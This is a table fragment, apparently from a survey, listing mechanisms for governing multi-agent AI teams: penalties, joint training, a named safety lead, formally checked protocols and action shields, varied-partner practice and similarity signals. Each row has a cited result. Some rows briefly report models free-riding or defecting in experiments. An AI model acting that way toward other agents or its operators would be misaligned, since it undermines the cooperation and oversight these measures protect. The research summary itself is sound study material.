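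| Norms, fines and taxes | Monitoring and the power to impose penalties | Platform operator or government | Removing a manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 points in mixed groups with a free-riding model (Seyedin and colleagues) |
| Joint team training | A shared result, one owner and a way to assign credit | Company that owns all the agents | A revision team beat a model trained alone on maths at three small sizes (Zeng and colleagues) |
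| Assigned responsibility | A named safety lead with authority over the others' work | Whoever sets up the team | Most reliable remedy in nine-agent software teams when combined with a written specification (Srinivasan and colleagues) |
| Checked protocols and shields | A formal model and control over agents' actions | Organisation that runs the system | Checked protocols cut deadlock and similar failures from 31.1% to 14.1% (Xia and colleagues) |
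| Practice with varied partners | A pool of agents that behave differently | Developer or testing organisation | Practising with past versions raised scores in Split No-Comm from 82.7 to 111.4 (Piche and colleagues) |
| Similarity signals | A truthful measure of how alike two agents' decisions are | Independent evaluator | Six of nine models went from full defection to full cooperation as the stated score rose (Kundu and colleagues) |
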